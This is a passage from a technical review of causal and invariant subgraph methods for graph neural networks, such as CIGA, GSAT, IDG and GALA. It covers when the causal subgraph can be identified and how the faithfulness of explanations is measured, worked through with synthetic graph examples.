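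The second version of CIGA doesn't need to know the size of C. Without a size limit, the extractor could return the whole graph, since including the base doesn't hurt the objective. CIGA therefore also trains the model to predict the label from the remainder. The base helps with that prediction, so this trains the extractor to leave it out of R. To keep C from moving into the remainder too, CIGA requires the remainder to be no more informative about the label than R is.

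Chen and colleagues prove that any exact solution of either version minimizes the error in the worst environment, given their causal models and some further conditions. For example, the process that turns C into a graph must be reversible, and every training environment must contribute the same number of graphs. In practice, training optimizes an approximation, and nobody knows whether it has reached an exact solution.

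Rao, Xie and colleagues (2024) use a similar signal in *Incorporating Retrieval-based Causal Learning with Information Bottlenecks for Interpretable Graph Neural Networks*. Their method, RC-GNN, retrieves graphs with the same predicted label and looks for the information they share with the input. It then compresses the result with what the researchers call a causal module. Retrieval alone wouldn't remove the tree from most houses in Spurious-Motif, because both houses have a tree in 81% of pairs.

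### Adding noise to the edges

Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, find important edges by randomly deleting edges during training. Their method, GSAT, computes a probability for every edge and keeps the edge with that probability in each pass. The classifier then predicts from the remaining graph.

Training minimizes the prediction loss plus a weighted penalty, which for each edge is

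p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Here q is a default probability, usually 0.7. With that value, the penalty is zero when p = 0.7, 0.36 when p = 1 and 1.20 when p = 0. GSAT's penalty is therefore lowest when an edge is kept with probability q, whereas ordinary size penalties are lowest when the edge is dropped.

In the example of the house on a tree, if every edge has p = 0.7, all six edges of the house are kept in only 12% of passes, so the classifier usually receives an incomplete house. Raising p to 1 for these edges adds 2.1 to the penalty before weighting, but the classifier then always receives the whole house. If the house is enough to determine the label, raising p to 1 for the tree's edges also increases the penalty but doesn't improve the prediction. After training, the edges with p close to 1 are the explanation.

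This procedure doesn't require environments or a fixed size for C, and the selected edges don't have to be connected. In one example, Miao and colleagues trained GSAT to distinguish graphs with two houses from graphs with three, and it highlighted all the houses. Of the changes they tested, replacing the random deletions with fixed weights between 0 and 1 did the most harm.

GSAT approximates an objective known as the information bottleneck,

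maximize MI(R; Y) − w × MI(R; G),

where w is a weight. The second term limits how much of the graph gets through. Miao and colleagues offer a proof that C is the best choice of R for any w between 0 and 1, if the label is an invertible function of C plus noise that is independent of the graph. "Invertible" means that different causal subgraphs never produce the same label. This is a demanding condition for molecules. In the version of MUTAG that Miao and colleagues use, both NO₂ and NH₂ count as correct explanations of the label "mutagenic".

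The proof also sets MI(G; C | Y) to zero. Since C is part of G, this is true only if the label determines C exactly, which noise in the label would normally prevent. In the two-piece graphs, 0.81 bits of uncertainty about C remain once the label is known. The motif in these graphs has 0.19 bits of information about the label and the base has 0.39. The second term is the same for both, so the information bottleneck ranks the base above the motif for any value of w. In Spurious-Motif, the motif has 1.58 bits and the base has 1.02, so the motif ranks higher. This fits Chen and colleagues' view that an earlier method based on the information bottleneck works only in the fully informative case.

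### Inferring the environments

MoleOOD and GIL, two methods from 2022, try to reconstruct the missing environment labels. Qiu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization*, report that both do so by unsupervised clustering, which sorts examples into groups by similarity. The environment should show itself in the spurious part of the graph, so it makes sense to cluster the remainders:

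1. The extractor splits each graph into a candidate for C and a remainder.
2. A clustering algorithm groups the graphs by the representations of their remainders.
3. The model treats each group as an environment, and a penalty discourages candidates whose relation to the label differs between groups.
4. The extractor improves, and the process repeats with the new remainders.

This works in Spurious-Motif. If the extractor selects the motif, the remainders form three groups, trees, ladders and wheels, and the motif determines the label in each group. If it selects the base, the groups are houses, cycles and cranes. Graphs with a tree base then have the label "house" in the first group and "cycle" in the second, so the penalty detects the mistake.

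In the two-piece graphs, the same penalty favors the wrong subgraph. The base depends on the label, so grouping graphs by their bases changes the relation between motif and label. Graphs with a house motif have the label "house" 94% of the time in the group with trees, but 35% of the time in the group with ladders. If the extractor selects the base instead, the graphs are grouped by motif, and those with a tree have the label "house" 94% of the time in one group and 65% in the other. This gap is smaller, so the penalty favors the base. Real environments wouldn't cause this problem, because the motif would match the label 75% of the time in each of them.

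*Improving out-of-distribution generalization in graphs via hierarchical semantic environments* (2024) infers environments at several levels. It analyzes a drug-discovery dataset with 6,881 scaffolds, the core structures of molecules, and treats each scaffold as an environment. Some scaffolds resemble each other and many don't, so dividing them once into a few groups would lose much of the information about how they are related.

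The 2024 method also looks for environments that give information about the label beyond what the spurious part gives. Grouping graphs into trees, ladders and wheels fails this test, because the base already determines the group. Grouping them by supplier would pass, but so would grouping them by label, which is useless for finding C, so the method can't rely on this condition alone.

*Soft causal learning for generalized molecule property prediction* (2025) questions whether a method should focus on an invariant subgraph. It argues that the relations between molecular subgraphs and properties are complex, and it also models the environment.

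### Using the norm to detect shift

Qiu and colleagues want to avoid both environment labels and clustering. Their method, IDG, uses the norm of a subgraph's representation, meaning the length of the vector that the GNN computes for it. Their reasoning has three parts:

1. The causal subgraph changes less between environments than the rest of the graph does.
2. When inputs differ from the training data, a GNN's representations have smaller norms.
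3. An extractor that looks for large norms should therefore find the causal subgraph.

IDG scores the edges and keeps a fixed share of them, usually half. The classifier and the extractor are both trained to predict the label, but the extractor's loss also falls as the norm of the selected subgraph's representation rises. A further term pushes edge scores toward 0 or 1. Training alternates between the extractor and the classifier, with one held fixed while the other is updated.

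The second part of the argument has some experimental support. Qiu and colleagues trained GNNs, then randomly deleted edges from the input graphs and added the same number elsewhere. The more edges they changed, the smaller the norms became and the less accurate the predictions were. They attribute this to the networks' weight matrices, which respond strongly to only a few directions. In their toy example, a matrix turns one input of length 1 into a vector of length √2 and another into a vector of length 0. Familiar inputs tend to line up with the strong directions more than unfamiliar ones do.

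This makes the norm a reasonable measure of how familiar an input is, but a familiar subgraph isn't necessarily causal. During training, IDG computes norms on the training graphs, where a tree that accompanies 90% of the houses is very familiar. Randomly rewired graphs also don't test the choice between a motif and a base that are both common.

The theory also doesn't show that maximizing the norm would recover the whole of C. Qiu and colleagues have a theorem that C shifts less between environments than any other subgraph, but they assume that environments tend to affect S more than C. The theorem also fails for parts of C if "shift" means a change in how often subgraphs occur, because the roofs of the houses can't shift more than the houses themselves, and an empty subgraph doesn't shift at all. For this case, the proof switches to the joint distribution of the subgraph and the label. The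 norm depends only on the subgraph, so this part of the proof doesn't apply to it.

The assumption about environments and the requirement that the subgraph predict the label therefore together justify the word "causal". Qiu and colleagues defend the assumption for molecules by arguing that functional groups are few and stable while the rest of the molecule varies widely. That may be true of some collections, but it is false for the three suppliers, who differ as much in their motifs as in their bases.

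Their experiments also suggest that the norm is only part of the reason IDG works. Without the norm term, IDG kept more than half of its advantage over ordinary training on each of four datasets. On one set of graphs with planted motifs, adding the term raised the share of selected edges that belonged to the motif from 69% to 74%, and the share of the motif's edges that were selected from 40% to 44%, so IDG still missed more than half of the motif.

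### Signals and assumptions

| Method | Signal used to tell C from S | Assumption the signal needs |
|---|---|---|
| DIR | C predicts the label when paired with other graphs' remainders | C is unique, separable from S and a better predictor than S |
| GREA | Same as DIR, with vectors added together | The remainder doesn't affect the label, and the rationale contains no shortcut that predicts better than C |
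| CIGA | C is similar in graphs with the same label | C varies no more than S among graphs with the same label |
| RC-GNN | Graphs with the same predicted label share C | Those graphs differ in their spurious parts |
| GSAT | Randomly deleting edges of C harms prediction | C and the label determine each other |
| MoleOOD, GIL | C has the same relation to the label in every inferred environment | The inferred groups behave like real environments |
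| IDG | The representation of C has a large norm | Environments change C less than S, and the norm reflects this |

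## Can the data reveal which subgraph is causal?

Every method in the table above needs an assumption because graphs and labels alone don't determine which subgraph is causal. The causal subgraph is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions together leave only one possible answer. Without assumptions, two subgraphs can explain the same data equally well, and collecting more data of the same kind won't show which one is causal.

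### Two worlds with the same data

In their 2023 paper, Chen and colleagues show this with graphs made of two pieces, C and S. C fails to match the label with probability α, and S with probability β. They use two environments, one with (α, β) = (0.2, 0.1) and the other with (0.2, 0.3). Assume each environment supplies the same number of graphs.

We can imagine a motif world, in which the motif is C and the base is S, and a base world, in which these roles are swapped. The table gives the share of graphs in which each piece matches the label.

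| | Motif matches | Base matches |
|---|---|---|
| Motif world, environment 1 | 80% | 90% |
| Motif world, environment 2 | 80% | 70% |
| Motif world, pooled | 80% | 80% |
| Base world, environment 1 | 90% | 80% |
| Base world, environment 2 | 70% | 80% |
| Base world, pooled | 80% | 80% |

Anyone who knows which environment each graph came from can tell the two worlds apart by finding the piece that matches the label at the same rate in every environment. Pooling the graphs without recording their environments removes this difference. In both worlds, the motif and the base both match the label in 64% of the pooled graphs, only the motif matches in 16%, only the base in 16%, and neither in 4%.

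An algorithm that receives the pooled data therefore has the same input in both worlds and cannot distinguish them. Whether it selects the motif or the base, it is wrong in the world where the other is causal. A million more graphs would only make the estimates of the four percentages more precise.

The two pieces don't have to be equally good predictors for this to happen. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) had already given an example with unequal predictors, using colored digits like those in the tests of invariant risk minimization. In the pooled data, the digit's shape matches the label 75% of the time and its color 85% of the time. Shape could be causal, with color matching 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. Or color could be causal, with shape matching 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

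The colored-digit dataset of Arjovsky and colleagues already covers the first case. Lin and colleagues built a second dataset in which color is causal, and trained several models on each dataset. They tested the models in an environment where the non-causal feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Test accuracy if shape is causal | Test accuracy if color is causal |
|---|---|---|
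| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL, which infers environments | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimization with environment labels | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL does well in the middle column, the benchmark researchers normally use, but only because its built-in preference happens to suit that benchmark. Lin and colleagues also prove the general result that, for any mixture of environments of this kind, some other process produces the same inputs and labels but has different invariant features. Graph methods that infer environments, such as MoleOOD and GIL, face the same limit.

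### How recombination can erase the cause

DIR and GREA create new graphs instead of inferring environments, and these graphs make the data worse if the extractor first selects the wrong subgraph. For example, suppose the extractor selects the base in 1,000 pooled graphs with α = 0.25 and β = 0.15, where the motif is causal. Recombination then joins every base to every motif and gives each new graph the label of the graph that supplied its base.

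The base still matches the label 85% of the time. The motif now comes from an arbitrary graph, and half of all motifs are houses, so it matches the label only half the time. Recombination has turned (0.25, 0.15) into (0.5, 0.15), and the causal motif is useless for prediction in the new graphs. Keeping the original graphs hardly helps, because in a batch of 32 they make up only 32 of 1,024 examples, and the motif matches the label in about 51% of the total.

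If the extractor had started with the motif, the same procedure would have produced (0.25, 0.5) and removed the shortcut as intended. Recombination therefore reinforces whichever subgraph the extractor selects first, which is probably the base in these data.

### Two assumptions and an algorithm

Chen and colleagues respond to their own impossibility results with two assumptions:

- *Variation sufficiency* means that for every spurious subgraph, there are two training environments in which its relation to the label differs, while C's relation to the label is the same in both.
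- *Variation consistency* means that either C or S is the stronger predictor of the label, and that the order is the same in all training environments.

The first assumption rules out the earlier case of a base with the same β in every environment, which can't be detected even with environment labels. The second rules out the example with (0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3), where S is the stronger predictor in one environment and the weaker in the other. Chen and colleagues consider the second assumption realistic for molecules, because they doubt that the way people collect data could change whether a functional group, such as OH, or the scaffold is the stronger predictor.

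Earlier methods each assumed a particular order of strength for C and S, but not the same order. CIGA requires C to be at least as strong as S. Chen and colleagues, who introduced it in 2022, reason that the labels depend on C alone, so graphs with the same label should vary less in C than in S. *Debiasing Graph Neural Networks via Learning Disentangled Causal Substructure* (2022) addresses severely biased data, where the spurious part is easier to learn and dominates the prediction. Its method, DisC, finds the part that is easy to learn and then treats what remains as causal. A user would have to know which situation applies before choosing between the two methods.

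The 2023 paper offers GALA, short for "Graph invAriant Learning Assistant", as a method for both. It works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary GNN, called the assistant, on the pooled data. It should learn whichever pattern dominates.
2. Record the assistant's prediction for every training graph.
3. For each graph, find positive examples, which have the same label but a different prediction from the assistant, and negative examples, which have a different label but the same prediction.
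4. Train the extractor to select subgraphs that resemble those of the positive examples and differ from those of the negative ones. Train the classifier to predict the label from the selected subgraph.

For example, a graph might have a house motif on a tree base and the label "house", again with α = 0.25 and β = 0.15. The assistant has learned to predict from the base, so it predicts "house". The positive examples are graphs labeled "house" that the assistant classifies as "cycle", so they have ladder bases. The negative examples are graphs labeled "cycle" that have tree bases. The extractor does poorly if it selects the base, because none of the positive examples share it and all of the negative ones do. It does better if it selects the motif, because 75% of the positive examples and 25% of the negative ones have a house. CIGA favors the base on the same data.

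Chen and colleagues prove that GALA finds C under the two assumptions and some further conditions. One is that the size of C is known. Another is that, given the label, the spurious parts of the graphs the assistant gets right carry no information about the spurious parts of those it gets wrong.

### Could a practitioner check the assumptions?

Variation sufficiency concerns environments, so nobody can test it on pooled data. If the data recorded which laboratory each example came from, a chemist could test whether a subgraph's relation to the label differs between laboratories. But a spurious subgraph whose relation to the label was the same in every laboratory would pass every test that the causal subgraph C passes, so the chemist would need some other reason to reject it.

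Pooled data also can't show whether variation consistency holds. Pooled data with β = 0.15 could come from environments with β = 0.1 and β = 0.2, where the base is always stronger than a motif with α = 0.25. The same data could also come from environments with β = 0.02 and β = 0.28, where the base is stronger in the first and the motif is stronger in the second.

A more serious problem is that the two assumptions together don't determine which subgraph is causal. Chen and colleagues write that variation consistency resolves the counterexample of Lin and colleagues, but it does not. If shape is causal, color is the stronger predictor in both environments, at 90% and 80% against 75% for shape. If color is causal, it is still the stronger predictor in both, at 85% against 80% and 70% for shape. In both cases the strength of the spurious feature varies and the order is consistent, so the two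 explanations produce identical pooled data while satisfying both assumptions.

A consistent order helps only if someone knows what it is, as CIGA and DisC assume, or has some other way to distinguish the pieces. On the pooled data from this example, an assistant that follows the stronger feature leads GALA to select the weaker one, which is correct if shape is causal and wrong if color is. Chen and colleagues argue that when C is stronger, the assistant will learn both C and S, which would change how it splits the graphs. But the assistant can't split the graphs differently depending on whether shape or color is causal, because the data are the same in both cases. GALA still did well in their synthetic tests whichever piece was stronger, so other differences between the pieces, such as their size or how easily a GNN learns them, probably helped.

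Later methods still need such assumptions. For IDG, Qiu and colleagues assume that C fully determines the label. The invariance of P(Y | C) follows from that assumption, not from the data.

### How many environments are enough?

Environment labels solve the problem of the two worlds, but they may not be enough when there are many spurious features. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) study a model with a label, some invariant features, and d spurious features whose averages differ between environments. They assume known environments and unlimited data. If the observed data are a linear function of these features, a linear version of invariant risk minimization recovers the best invariant predictor when there are more than d environments. With d or fewer environments, its best solution uses spurious features.

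An invariance test can miss a spurious feature that combines several measurements. Suppose two laboratories each take two spurious measurements of every molecule, with the same amount of noise in each. For mutagenic molecules, the measurements average 1 and 3 in the first laboratory, and 3 and 1 in the second. For harmless molecules, the averages are the same with a minus sign. The test would reject either measurement alone, because its relation to the label differs between the laboratories. But their sum averages 4 for mutagenic molecules and −4 for harmless ones in both laboratories, so it passes. A third laboratory with averages of 3 and 3 for mutagenic molecules would show that the sum is spurious, because the sum would average 6 there. In a laboratory where those averages were −2 and −2, a model that relied on the sum would get nearly every molecule wrong.

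Each new environment typically rules out one such combination, so data with 50 spurious features need 51 environments. Arjovsky and colleagues proved a similar theorem but called it pessimistic, reporting that two environments were often enough in their experiments. This is consistent with Rosenfeld and colleagues' result, because the experiments with colored digits have only one spurious feature. Kamath and colleagues proved that for two-piece data, any two environments with different values of β are enough to determine all the invariant predictors, but real molecules differ in many more ways than two-piece data do.

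When the data are a nonlinear function of the features, even many environments may not be enough to identify the invariant features. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the spurious features wherever training examples are common and uses them everywhere else. It incurs almost no penalty because it uses them on only a tiny fraction of the training data. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it uses them on nearly every input, and if the spurious correlations reverse, it is almost always wrong. The theorem shows that such predictors exist and score well on the training objective, but not that training would find one. Still, a low penalty is weak evidence that a model has found the invariant features.

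The practical penalty checks only the effect of scaling all the outputs, which is why training with it did worse than ordinary training in the earlier example with α = 0.1. On a scale from −1 to 1, the truly invariant predictor outputs 0.8 for a graph with a house motif, whatever the base is. Kamath and colleagues found another solution, which outputs 0.96 when the motif and base both suggest "house" and 0.29 when only the motif does. In the two training environments, it is too confident in the first case and not confident enough in the second. These errors cancel, so scaling the outputs wouldn't reduce the error, and the penalty is zero. This solution also has a lower training error than the invariant predictor, so the method selects the wrong solution.

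Sampling noise can also make the strict form of this penalty fail. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which it works and changed α from exactly 0.25 to 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251, with similarly small changes to β. The only solution left was to output zero for every input. Differences this small occur by chance in any finite sample. A softer penalty can tolerate them, but someone has to decide how much variation to allow.

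More recent results require fewer environments but add other conditions. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm for a variant of the linear model. The number of environments it needs is proportional to the logarithm of the number of spurious features, so going from 50 spurious features to 2,500 would only double the number of environments. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Montagna and Locatello, 2026) proves that one base environment and two others are enough to recover the causal diagram between observed variables, even if the relations are nonlinear.

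Montagna and Locatello's theorem is hard to apply to subgraphs because it requires a fixed list of variables. It also assumes that no hidden variable influences two of the observed ones, and that the random influences on every variable, including the label, change between environments. P(Y | C) would then usually change too, whereas most graph methods assume it stays the same. One advantage is that they can detect from the data when some variables haven't changed enough.

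### Labels that no small subgraph determines

All of this assumes that a small causal subgraph exists. That is reasonable if a molecule is mutagenic because it contains a particular chemical group, but some labels depend on a count or on the whole graph.

Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, analyze what the training objectives of GSAT and similar models reward. They assume the model is always right and its extractor either keeps or drops each edge. The objective is then minimized exactly when each explanation is a smallest subgraph that gets the same prediction as the whole graph. They call these subgraphs *trivial explanations*, which they renamed *minimal explanations* in the conference version.

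For some labels, such explanations reveal very little. Suppose one classifier checks whether a graph has at least one edge, and another checks whether every node has an edge. Both output yes for a triangle, and a single edge is a smallest explanation for both, even though their rules differ. If a graph has two connected nodes and a third node on its own, the second classifier outputs no because of the isolated node. But any one of the three nodes, cut out of the graph, has no edge, so each is an equally good explanation by this standard.

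A stricter standard requires the prediction to stay the same whichever of the remaining parts of the graph are put back. In formal logic, a minimal subgraph that meets this standard is called a prime implicant explanation. If the rule is that every node must have an edge, the explanation has to include an edge at every node, so it grows with the graph. For a graph with 30 nodes, it needs at least 15 edges.

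A different difficulty arises when the label depends on counts. Azzolin and colleagues created a dataset called RedBlueNodes, in which the label is the more common of two node colors. Suppose a graph has 30 red nodes and 20 blue ones. A single red node on its own is enough to get the answer "red". Under the stricter standard, an explanation needs 21 red nodes, so that red still outnumbers blue when all the blue nodes are added back. Any 21 of the 30 will do, so there are more than 14 million equally good explanations. No environment label or experiment could single out one of them as causal, because the cause is the difference between the two totals.

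When the label depends on whether a motif is present, the smallest explanations also meet the stricter standard. The theory supports subgraph explanations for tasks like Spurious-Motif, but it doesn't show that the labels in a new dataset depend on a motif in this way.

Azzolin and colleagues propose dual-channel GNNs for cases where this is uncertain. One channel is a self-explainable GNN that searches for a subgraph. The other applies a linear rule, such as "more red nodes than blue", to the sum of all node features. A small network combines the two outputs, and its training favors dropping a channel that isn't needed.

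On RedBlueNodes, the combined models used only the rule and reached 100% accuracy, which fell to 50% when the rule was removed. On GOODMotif, where the label depends on a motif, they used only the subgraph channel. On a third dataset, which requires both a cycle and at least two red nodes, they used both channels, and removing either one reduced accuracy from 100% to 50–60%. These tasks are synthetic and their rules are simple enough for a linear model, so the results show that the idea can work, but not that it will find a complicated rule.

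Results on real data suggest that some benchmarks are poor tests of subgraph explanations. On Graph-SST2, where models classify the sentiment of sentences represented as graphs, two of the three dual-channel models relied on the rule and were slightly more accurate than the versions without it. On AIDS, a collection of molecules, a simple rule about the number of nodes is enough for a perfect score. The number of atoms seems unlikely to make a molecule active, so this rule may itself be a shortcut. A dual-channel model can show that a count predicts the label, but determining whether the count causes the label is the same identification problem.

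The extra channel also doesn't reliably protect against shortcuts in the subgraph channel. It raised one model's accuracy from 65% to 82% on one GOODMotif test with shifted data, but lowered the same model's accuracy from 62% to 43% on another.

### Dates, expert knowledge and experiments

If nobody has recorded environments, other information about the data may serve instead, such as when or where each example was collected. Lin and colleagues use such information to search for a grouping of the examples in which the current features' relation to the label varies as much as possible between groups. At the same time, their method searches for features whose relation to the label stays stable across the groups.

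Extra information can help identify the causal features only if it meets two conditions, which Lin and colleagues prove are necessary for their method. It must not help predict the label once the causal features are known. And for every spurious feature, some way of grouping the data by this information must show that the feature's relationship to the label is unstable. For example, the dose at which a laboratory tests a molecule would be a bad choice, since dose affects the label directly. The date of the test might be a good one, provided that the procedure hasn't changed over time.

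They tested the method on satellite data, training models to classify land cover outside Africa and testing them in Africa. Ordinary training reached 58.3% accuracy. The new method reached 66.1% with location as the extra information and 62.5% with climate. They attribute the lower accuracy with climate to the direct help it gives in predicting land cover, which breaks the first condition.

Chen and colleagues object that such information is often missing for graphs, and that nobody can verify the conditions without further assumptions. The second objection is correct, but it also applies to their own assumptions. A chemist can at least argue about whether a date or a place affects the label, which is easier than judging whether one unknown subgraph predicts better than another.

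Expert knowledge could also decide more directly between two candidates that fit the data equally well. A chemist may know that a certain group reacts with DNA, or that a certain scaffold is common only because one supplier sells it. But then much of the evidence for the causal claim comes from the chemist, and the model's subgraph partly repeats what the chemist already knew. Experts also know least about new classes of molecules, where a reliable explanation would be most useful.

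Experiments can reveal the causal piece without anyone already knowing which it is. In the pooled data from the motif world and the base world, half of the houses on ladders have the label "house" whichever piece is causal, so even a million pooled graphs could not settle the question. An experimenter who can build new graphs and have them labeled could almost certainly settle it with 20 houses on ladders, provided that the causal piece comes before the label, as a molecule's structure comes before its test result. About 16 of the 20 should get the label "house" if the motif is causal, and about 4 if the base is.

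## What does it mean to intervene on part of a graph?

In a synthetic dataset such as Spurious-Motif, a program generates each graph by attaching a motif, such as a house, to a base S. The intervention do(S = ladder) means running that program again with the same house and a ladder as the base. Molecules and social networks have no such program, and their parts are hard to change separately. Removing one part of a graph also usually affects how a GNN processes the rest.

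### Where the pieces meet

Suppose an edge joins a bottom corner of a house to a tree. The corner has three neighbors, two in the house and one in the tree. Deleting the tree removes one neighbor, so the corner receives two messages per round instead of three.

The effect of removing the tree spreads through the house. Consider a simple GNN in which every node starts with the number 1 and, in each round, adds its neighbors' numbers to its own. If the tree node at the joint has two other neighbors, the corner's number after two rounds is 15 with the tree and 10 without it. After three rounds, removing the tree has changed the number of every node in the house, even though the house's own nodes and edges are the same.

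Deleting the tree also makes the graph smaller. If the model adds up all the nodes' numbers at the end, five nodes give a much lower total than twenty. A changed prediction could therefore mean that the tree held information about the label, that the corner lost a message, or that the model reacts to the graph's size.

Molecules also have to satisfy the rules of bonding. A carbon atom normally has four bonds, so deleting a carbon–hydrogen bond from a molecular graph leaves a carbon with three bonds and a hydrogen with none, a structure that wouldn't appear in a chemical collection.

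An intervention on a subgraph therefore needs a fuller description than do(S = s). The description must specify which pieces can replace S, how each one attaches to C, and what stays the same. For example, even "S = tree" covers trees of every size, attached at any of several points. In practice, the intervention is a rule that turns one graph into many altered graphs and assigns each a probability.

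Allowing every possible change doesn't solve the problem. In their 2025 paper on faithfulness, Azzolin and colleagues point out that if the rule for changing the graph can add new parts, a perfect explanation may not exist. For example, it could attach a cycle to a graph that contains a house, and the model might then predict "cycle" even if it had relied only on the house before.

### Six ways to alter a graph

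Researchers use several operations to test or find an explanation.

| Operation | What stays fixed | Could the result occur in the data? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete everything outside the explanation | The explanation's nodes and edges, but not the size of the graph or the number of neighbors at the joint | Rarely, since no training graph is a bare house |
| Set the features outside the explanation to zero | All nodes and edges | Rarely, since every atom belongs to some element |
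| Delete random edges outside the explanation | The explanation and most of the rest | Sometimes, though a molecule may break the rules of bonding |
| Attach the remainder of another graph | The explanation | Often for synthetic graphs, less often for molecules |
| Recombine internal representations | The numbers that the GNN computed for the explanation | There is no altered graph to check |
| Replace messages with noise | All nodes and edges, and the average size of the messages | There is no altered graph to check |

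Setting features to zero avoids the problem at the joint but keeps the shape of the base. If the base is a tree, a model that recognizes trees by their shape may still recognize it.

Attaching the subgraph to the rest of another graph comes closest to do(S = s), but we need a rule for connecting the two pieces. Azzolin and colleagues connect them at random. That works for house-shaped and ladder-shaped pieces, but a random bond between pieces of two molecules could give a carbon atom five bonds, when it normally forms at most four. Attaching the pieces is also slow for large graphs.

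Recombining internal representations, as DIR and GREA do in training, is faster. Azzolin and colleagues reject this as a way to measure faithfulness because the explanation's representation, like GREA's vectors, may still contain information from the rest of the original graph.

### How a model reacts to a bare house

Wu, Wang and colleagues, who developed DIR, also studied what happens when a GNN receives only the explanatory subgraph as input. For *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), they trained a model on 3,000 graphs, each with a house, a cycle or a crane attached to a random tree. They then took a graph that the model had correctly classified as "house" and deleted everything except the house. The model gave "house" a probability of only 0.21 for what remained, but 0.70 for another subgraph that contained less of the relevant structure.

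Across the dataset, the model's average score was 0.958 for full graphs and 0.438 for the correct motifs alone. Every graph in this dataset has a tree as its base, so the tree can't indicate the label. The score most likely dropped because the model had never processed a motif without a tree. The model classified many different subgraphs as cycles, so deletion hardly distinguished good explainers from bad ones.

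Several evaluation methods try to correct for this. According to *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026), GInX-Eval retrains the model on the altered graphs, while Robust Fidelity and F-Fidelity use random deletions or fine-tuning. Tai and colleagues found that lightly adapting the classifier reduced the problem in their own tests, though they still judge explanations mainly by agreement with human annotations.

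Retraining brings the altered graphs into the training distribution, but it also produces a different model. If the motif and the base both predict the label, a model retrained without the motif can rely on the base instead. The motif would then appear not to matter, even if the original model relied on it entirely.

One objection to insisting on familiar graphs comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues, who argue in *Towards Comprehensive and Prerequisite-Free Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* that explainers restricted to the training distribution do worse when the graphs to be explained come from a different one. Their own explainer sorts the training graphs into inferred environments and runs the model on subgraphs sampled from each. A chemist who plans to screen a new family of molecules does need to know how the model treats unfamiliar structures, but that is a reason to test it on molecules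 from that family, not on an isolated nitro group.

### One formula, many scores

Azzolin and colleagues show that the common measures of faithfulness all have the same form. Write f(G) for the label probabilities that the model computes from G, and d for a measure of the difference between two outputs. For an explanation R,

Suf(R) = average of d(f(G), f(G′)) over altered graphs G′ that keep R,

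Nec(R) = average of d(f(G), f(G′)) over altered graphs G′ that keep everything else.

A sufficient explanation has a low Suf, and a necessary one has a high Nec. Azzolin and colleagues rescale the two to exp(−Suf) and 1 − exp(−Nec), so that higher is better for both. The measures differ in the changes they allow and in how they compare outputs. These are the ones for sufficiency:

| Measure | Allowed changes | Comparison of outputs |
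|---|---|---|
| Unfaithfulness | Set features outside R to zero | Difference between all label probabilities |
| Fidelity minus | Set features outside R to zero and delete the edges there | Change in the predicted label's probability |
| Robust fidelity minus | Delete random edges outside R | Change in the predicted label's probability |
| Probability of sufficiency | Multiply everything outside R by its relevance score | Whether the predicted label stays the same |

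Whether an explanation looks sufficient can depend on which changes we allow. Suppose someone explains a prediction of the model that has learned "tree means house" by pointing to the house. If we delete one in twenty of the tree's edges, most of the tree remains, so the prediction will probably stay the same and the house will look sufficient. If we instead replace the tree with a tree, ladder or wheel chosen at random, the prediction changes two times in three. Azzolin and colleagues prove that the gap between sufficiency scores computed with different allowed changes can be as large as d allows.

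They also measured the effect on GSAT, CIGA and LECI, a third self-explainable GNN designed for changed data. The graphs had motifs attached to bases, and the scores measure sufficiency on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Bases | Allowed changes | LECI | GSAT | CIGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kinds as in training | Exchange the remainder or delete edges | 81 | 78 | 65 |
| Same kinds as in training | Delete edges only | 82 | 84 | 73 |
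| New kind | Exchange the remainder or delete edges | 83 | 76 | 85 |
| New kind | Delete edges only | 88 | 79 | 86 |

Each model comes first in at least one row. On the familiar bases, for example, LECI leads when exchanges are allowed and GSAT leads when they are not. Some of these reversals are weak evidence, because gaps of two or three points are within the variation between the five training runs, but CIGA's rise from 65 to 85 is larger than that variation. The order was stable on a dataset of colored digits, where LECI came first, GSAT second and CIGA third under all four conditions, though the scores varied by up to 15 points.

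A faithfulness score therefore means little unless its publisher also reports the allowed changes. Azzolin and colleagues warn that a bank could otherwise choose the changes that make its explanations of loan decisions look best. They recommend strict tests, with a wide range of changes, for high-stakes uses, but accept looser ones when only small changes are likely.

The same dependence exists outside graphs. Infidelity, a general score for explanations, compares the change in output that an explanation predicts when the input is altered with the change that occurs. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) writes it as an average over a distribution of input changes that the user must specify.

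### A line of nodes

A simple example shows a more basic fault in some measures of necessity. A GNN with one round of message passing classifies the node at the left end of a line of eleven nodes, joined by ten edges. That node receives a message only from its neighbor, so only the first of the ten edges affects the prediction.

A perfect explanation consists of only the first edge, while a bad one consists of all ten. Fidelity plus measures how far the output moves when the whole explanation is deleted. Deleting either explanation cuts the end node off from its only neighbor, so the output is the same and both get the same score.

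Deleting edges at random doesn't help if each edge has the same chance of deletion. If that chance is 30%, the first edge is deleted 30% of the time under either explanation. Azzolin and colleagues prove that the usual measures of necessity are insensitive to the number of irrelevant edges in an explanation.

Azzolin and colleagues solve this by deleting a fixed number of edges from each explanation. If they delete one edge, the perfect explanation always loses the edge that matters, while the bad one loses it only one time in ten. The number shouldn't depend on the size of the explanation, because larger explanations would then lose more edges and the advantage of the small one would disappear. It shouldn't depend on the size of the input graph either. Suppose an explanation has two edges, one of them relevant, and the number of edges deleted from it is 10% of the number in the graph. The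 relevant edge would disappear half the time in a graph with 10 edges, but always in a graph with 20. Azzolin and colleagues therefore base the number on the average graph size in the dataset.

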